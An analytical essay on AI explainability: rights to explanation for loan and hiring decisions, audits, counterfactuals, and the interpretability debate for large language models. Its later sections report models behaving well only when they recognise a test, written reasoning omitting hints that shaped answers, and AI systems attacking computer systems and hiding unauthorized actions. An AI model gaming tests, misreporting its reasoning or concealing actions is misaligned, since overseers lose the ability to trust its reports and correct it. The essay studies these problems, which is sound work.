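Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records show a debt-to-income ratio of 50%, when her true ratio is 35% and the limit is 40%. She will see that something is wrong if the bank tells her that a ratio below 40% would have been enough, but not if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

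The health care algorithm that wrongly used spending as a stand-in for medical need would have passed all these tests for most individual patients. A patient might have learned that higher past bills would have brought extra care, but researchers had to compare large groups to discover that bills understate the needs of Black patients. Huang and Grote treat such errors as a matter of justification and leave experts to find them.

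### Letting people ask several questions

As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm could have asked whether a better personality score would have got him the job, and then whether a different race would have. The company could not have chosen which counterfactual he saw, and he could have used facts about himself that it didn't know.

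The limit on questions is necessary because the answers can reveal the model or other people's data. If the bank answered with scores, an applicant could work out its whole loan formula from four well-chosen questions. Answering only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less each time, but a persistent applicant could still get close to the formula.

A limit on questions also means people can miss what they are looking for. With twenty questions, someone could test ten characteristics separately but only ten of their 45 pairs. Huang and Grote suggest either starting with the most plausible suspicions or spreading the questions over different kinds of feature. Many people won't know what to suspect, so Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, would provide caseworkers. They also suggest extending model cards, which are short documents about a model's performance, to list the features that matter most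 on average.

This means counterfactuals have much greater drawbacks than they first appeared to have. It could also help privileged people most, since they are better placed to change their details to suit the model. Huang and Grote leave open how serious the drawbacks can be before they are intolerable, but they argue that the critics' alternatives have a drawback too, because a system that relies only on regulators and outcome tests gives the individual nothing to do.

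### When a law needs to require reasons

Legislators can achieve several of the aims behind a right to explanation without giving anyone reasons for a particular decision:

| Aim | What could achieve it | Does the person need reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Find unequal results between groups | Audit of outcomes | No |
| Establish that a system is reliable | Independent tests before and during use | No |
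| Find people whose race or sex changed the result | Rerunning every past case with that feature changed | No |
| Correct wrong data | Showing people their records | No |
| Catch cases that don't fit the pattern | Appeal to a human who can consider new facts | Usually |
| Help people plan their next application | Counterfactuals, or rules simple enough to publish | Yes, unless the rules are public |

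The approach in the third row is possible only because machines can repeat a decision. An auditor could change the recorded race in every rejected application, see which results change, and contact those applicants, even if they suspected nothing. This wouldn't detect discrimination through proxies or discrimination based on characteristics that nobody recorded.

Explaining an individual decision is most useful when the grounds for a complaint depend on something that only the person affected knows. No auditor would know about Yaojun's thalassemia or Behm's good record at work. A right to appeal helps such people only if they know what to appeal against. Vredenburgh also points out that people who are told why they lost a state benefit can't get the decision overturned unless there is an appeals process.

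Human review needs similar support, because a reviewer who sees only the model's score has little basis for disagreeing with it. Adding an explanation may not help, as the experiment with clinicians showed, but hearing from the applicant gives the reviewer new evidence to weigh.

Relying on individuals to find errors can leave most of them undiscovered. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, argue that a right to explanation puts the main burden on users, few of whom have ever used their existing right to see their data. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 refusals are mistakes and 3% of refused applicants ask for an explanation. If wrongly refused applicants are no more likely to ask than the others, explanations will reach only one or two of the 50. Checking a random sample of 100 refusals would reveal about five mistakes, and if these had a common cause, the bank could correct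 the rest too. Edwards and Veale also point out that explanations often come too late to help the person who asked.

Strandburg (2019) notes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the debate has focused on explanations to the people affected, though some scholars have criticized this and stressed public accountability. Existing laws use both approaches. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), New York City requires bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools, while Colorado's rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires explanations of consequential decisions. Neither approach can replace the other, because an audit can't show that a test misjudged a particular applicant, and a gap between groups isn't visible in one applicant's explanation.

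In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost in providing explanations and argue that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their total costs. A law could keep costs down by giving everyone their record and the main factors in the decision, and reserving repeated queries and caseworkers for people with a plausible complaint. The law would also have to require that the factors be accurate. Babic and Cohen call common explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they produce their explanations after the fact, and say they are often of very little value to legislators who want transparency.

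Vredenburgh suggests that governments could also reduce people's need for a personal explanation of any one credit-scoring model by making banks use several. An applicant whom one model misjudged could still get a loan under another.

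## Whether the arguments hold for large language models

A bank's loan model turns a fixed list of inputs into a score, which the bank can often check against later repayments. A large language model takes any text and continues it, so the same model can summarize a contract, advise a patient and, if it has access to a computer, repair software. Nobody can test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 words. Most are gibberish, but people keep finding uses for a model, and ways to trick it, that its developers never tried.

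Unlike a loan model, a language model can write explanations of its own answers and behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

The demand for interpretability in language models is largely about safety. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), gives the best-known version. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The argument has four steps:

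1. Developers grow language models more than they build them. Nobody programs the individual behaviors, so nobody can say precisely what produces them.
2. Training could therefore produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, although no one intended it.
3. Testers can't reliably discover this by interacting with the model, because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists.
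4. So people need a way to check a model that doesn't depend on its outward behavior.

The third step goes beyond Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument from incompleteness. In the pneumonia case, the test data did not reveal the problem with asthma, but the model had not distorted that data. Amodei worries about a fault that would also distort the evidence for it.

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, though Amodei himself bet that it would take five to ten years. Developers would have to avoid training a model directly on the checkup's results, because the model might learn to pass without losing the fault.

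Amodei proposed requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not ask for a law requiring the tests themselves, because the methods were too undeveloped for anyone to say what it should require.

Amodei was optimistic because of recent progress in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers had found more than 30 million features, or patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion. Researchers had also traced some chains of features. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Texas" feature becomes active, and together with "capital" it leads to "Austin".

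In an exercise more relevant to safety, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them.

### Doubts about feasibility and necessity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a full mechanistic understanding is feasible and deny that safety work needs it.

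Their main argument is that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for someone to keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If the explanation captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a far simpler model instead. A short explanation also has to leave out the unusual cases that fit no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

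They also think the field has a poor record. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. More recently, Sanchez and Yu compared several methods for interpreting language models with their model case from biology and found that the methods did poorly on some tiers of their scale.

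The compression argument is convincing for whole models, but people often need to know only one thing about a model. The asthma rule fits on one line, and doctors could act on it without understanding the rest of the pneumonia model. So the argument is a bigger problem for Amodei's checkup, which has to rule out many faults, than for a search for one fault.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favor representation engineering, which means finding a pattern of activity across many units that correlates with a property such as honesty, then strengthening or suppressing that pattern. They point out that a real MRI scan also shows the activity of brain areas and can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. They therefore disagree with Amodei mostly about how detailed the understanding has to be.

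### Doubts about sufficiency

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, denies that interpretability would be sufficient. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to believe that it was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. (He concedes that Amodei didn't go that far.)

Nanda now thinks that people who hold this view judge behavioral tests by a higher standard than interpretability. A deceptive model could fool the tests, but the tools for looking inside have serious flaws too. Networks store more concepts than they have units, so the concepts overlap, and every current method of separating them introduces errors. Someone who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He doubts that either approach will produce highly reliable safeguards for systems far smarter than people, by which he means perhaps a 99.9% chance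 of stopping a catastrophe. He is less confident about what might happen if AI systems take over much of the research.

He still wants to use both, because they may fail in different cases. Suppose behavioral tests would catch 80% of deceptive models and an internal check would catch 50%. If their failures are independent, only 10% of deceptive models would get past both. But to reduce that to 0.1%, developers would need eight independent internal checks of the same quality, and checks that use similar tools would probably tend to miss the same models.

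Nanda also doubts that interpretability is necessary for the first very powerful systems. He expects these to be easier to control than later ones, and would probably start with simpler methods, such as having another model read the systems' written reasoning.

### How the debate had moved by the end of 2026

At the end of 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. They were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own, though they couldn't rule out that it would succeed with more time. They now pick a safety problem, find a measurable task that can stand in for it, and try the simplest methods first, even if these involve no interpretability. This is close to Krishnan's advice to start from the goal.

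*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects to this approach. It describes the older research as a slow bet that understanding networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. The bet is reasonable if the worst faults are ones nobody has thought to measure, but it is hard to tell whether such research is making progress.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), presents interpretability as one of several independent safeguards, alongside better training and the monitoring of models in use. Amodei sees its special value as that people could in principle use it to work out what a model would do in situations they can't test. But researchers are far from knowing what every part of a language model does.

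Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as Nanda's. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but over the past year has shifted towards research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know why.

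So the two teams now agree more with Hendrycks and Hiscott about what is feasible, at least in the near term. But Lindsey considers interpretability more necessary than before, because people can learn less from what models write.

### When the model recognizes the test

VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* applies the track-record argument to language models. It warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand it. On this view, a system should be judged by whether it performs reliably under real conditions.

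Tests show how a model will perform in real use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Neural networks trained to read X-rays failed in new hospitals because the images there were different, a problem developers could fix by collecting more varied images. With language models, testing itself can change the behavior, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

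The clearest published case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested before releasing it in 2025. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them.

Anthropic's researchers then interfered with this recognition. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they took two prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other telling the model that it was talking to a real user. They measured the difference in the network's internal activity between the two and subtracted it while the model took the tests again. This time the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

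The true figure could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests. It could also be lower, because changing a network's activity can have side effects. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behavior comes from evaluation awareness. The figure also does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, since developers design many alignment tests to provoke bad behavior.

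Even so, the result undermines the usual calculation, in which 3,000 tests without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.1%. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of them. Then only 30 tests provide evidence about its behavior in use, and the upper bound rises to about 10%. If it recognizes every test, the tests set no upper bound on its error rate in use. Testers usually don't know which of these situations they are in.

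A reliabilist could reply that developers should test better. Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, or asking many copies of the model the same questions and looking for inconsistencies. Companies can also monitor models in use, which works well for frequent, minor errors but may reveal a rare, catastrophic one too late.

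The Sonnet 4.5 case supports looking inside models more than it supports understanding them. The researchers needed access to the network's activity, but they had only a very incomplete idea of what it was computing. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better than the simple subtraction. The researchers also used the method to make a behavioral test more informative, so in this case interpretability tools helped make the model's track record more reliable evidence rather than replacing it.

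### Explanations that models write themselves

A user can ask a language model to explain any answer, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Afroogh and colleagues call a model's account of its own output a self-explanation. Self-explanations are usually clear and can address exactly what the user wants to know, so they appear to solve the black box problem.

Rudin's dilemma about surrogates doesn't apply directly to a language model's written reasoning, because the model produces that reasoning itself. The model also processes its earlier text as it continues, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the reasoning may leave out other things that affected the answer.

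In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once alone and once with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. One kind of hint said that a Stanford professor favored that answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on the harder of two sets of questions.

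These models could use a hint without writing anything down. Nanda expects written reasoning to reveal more when a task is at the limit of a model's ability, because the model probably has to record intermediate steps. However, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record, but they don't show how often the newer models would mention a hint.

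A language model's written argument can be useful even if it played no part in producing the answer. If a model proves a theorem or quotes the clause that settles a contract dispute, readers can check the proof or the clause. Krishnan's distinction between causes and justifications favors language models in such cases. A written argument is less useful to someone refused a loan, who needs to know the actual reason, or to someone worried about deception, since a deceptive model could also write a good argument.

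Readers may not check carefully, either. Bansal and colleagues showed people short written arguments for the law questions, much like those that language models produce, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Which arguments gain and which lose

The track-record argument weakens the most when applied to large language models. It still works for tasks where people can check every answer, such as writing a program that has to pass a fixed set of tests, provided the tests cover what people want the program to do. It works badly for rare, serious misbehavior that a model might show only when it isn't being tested.

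Rudin's objection to explanations is stronger for large language models, because a model's explanation of itself can be as wrong as a surrogate model's and much more persuasive. Rudin's remedy of building readable models instead is weaker, since Nanda, Engels and colleagues see no sign that methods for doing so will become efficient enough for the most advanced systems. But if a court used a language model to predict reoffending, the remedy would still work just as well, because a short rule list can do that job.

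Krishnan is still right that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, in this case safety. It is harder to argue that they can achieve safety by other means, because the most obvious alternative is to measure outcomes, and a deceptive model could make those measurements misleading.

The comparison with opaque human decision-makers is also weaker for large language models. Employers manage employees without scanning their brains, even though employees may behave better when watched. But the problem of uniformity is worse for large language models. Amodei points out that different companies use similar training methods, so even their separate models may fail in similar ways.

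The argument about the meaning of "interpretability" largely holds for large language models. A company that says it has checked a model's internals for deception still has to specify what it looked for and how often its method finds it.

The case for explaining decisions to the people they affect doesn't change much either. A bank that used a language model to refuse loans would still owe applicants the real reasons, and couldn't just pass on the model's own explanation. Finding the real reasons with counterfactuals would take more work, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The bank would have to run each version of an application repeatedly.
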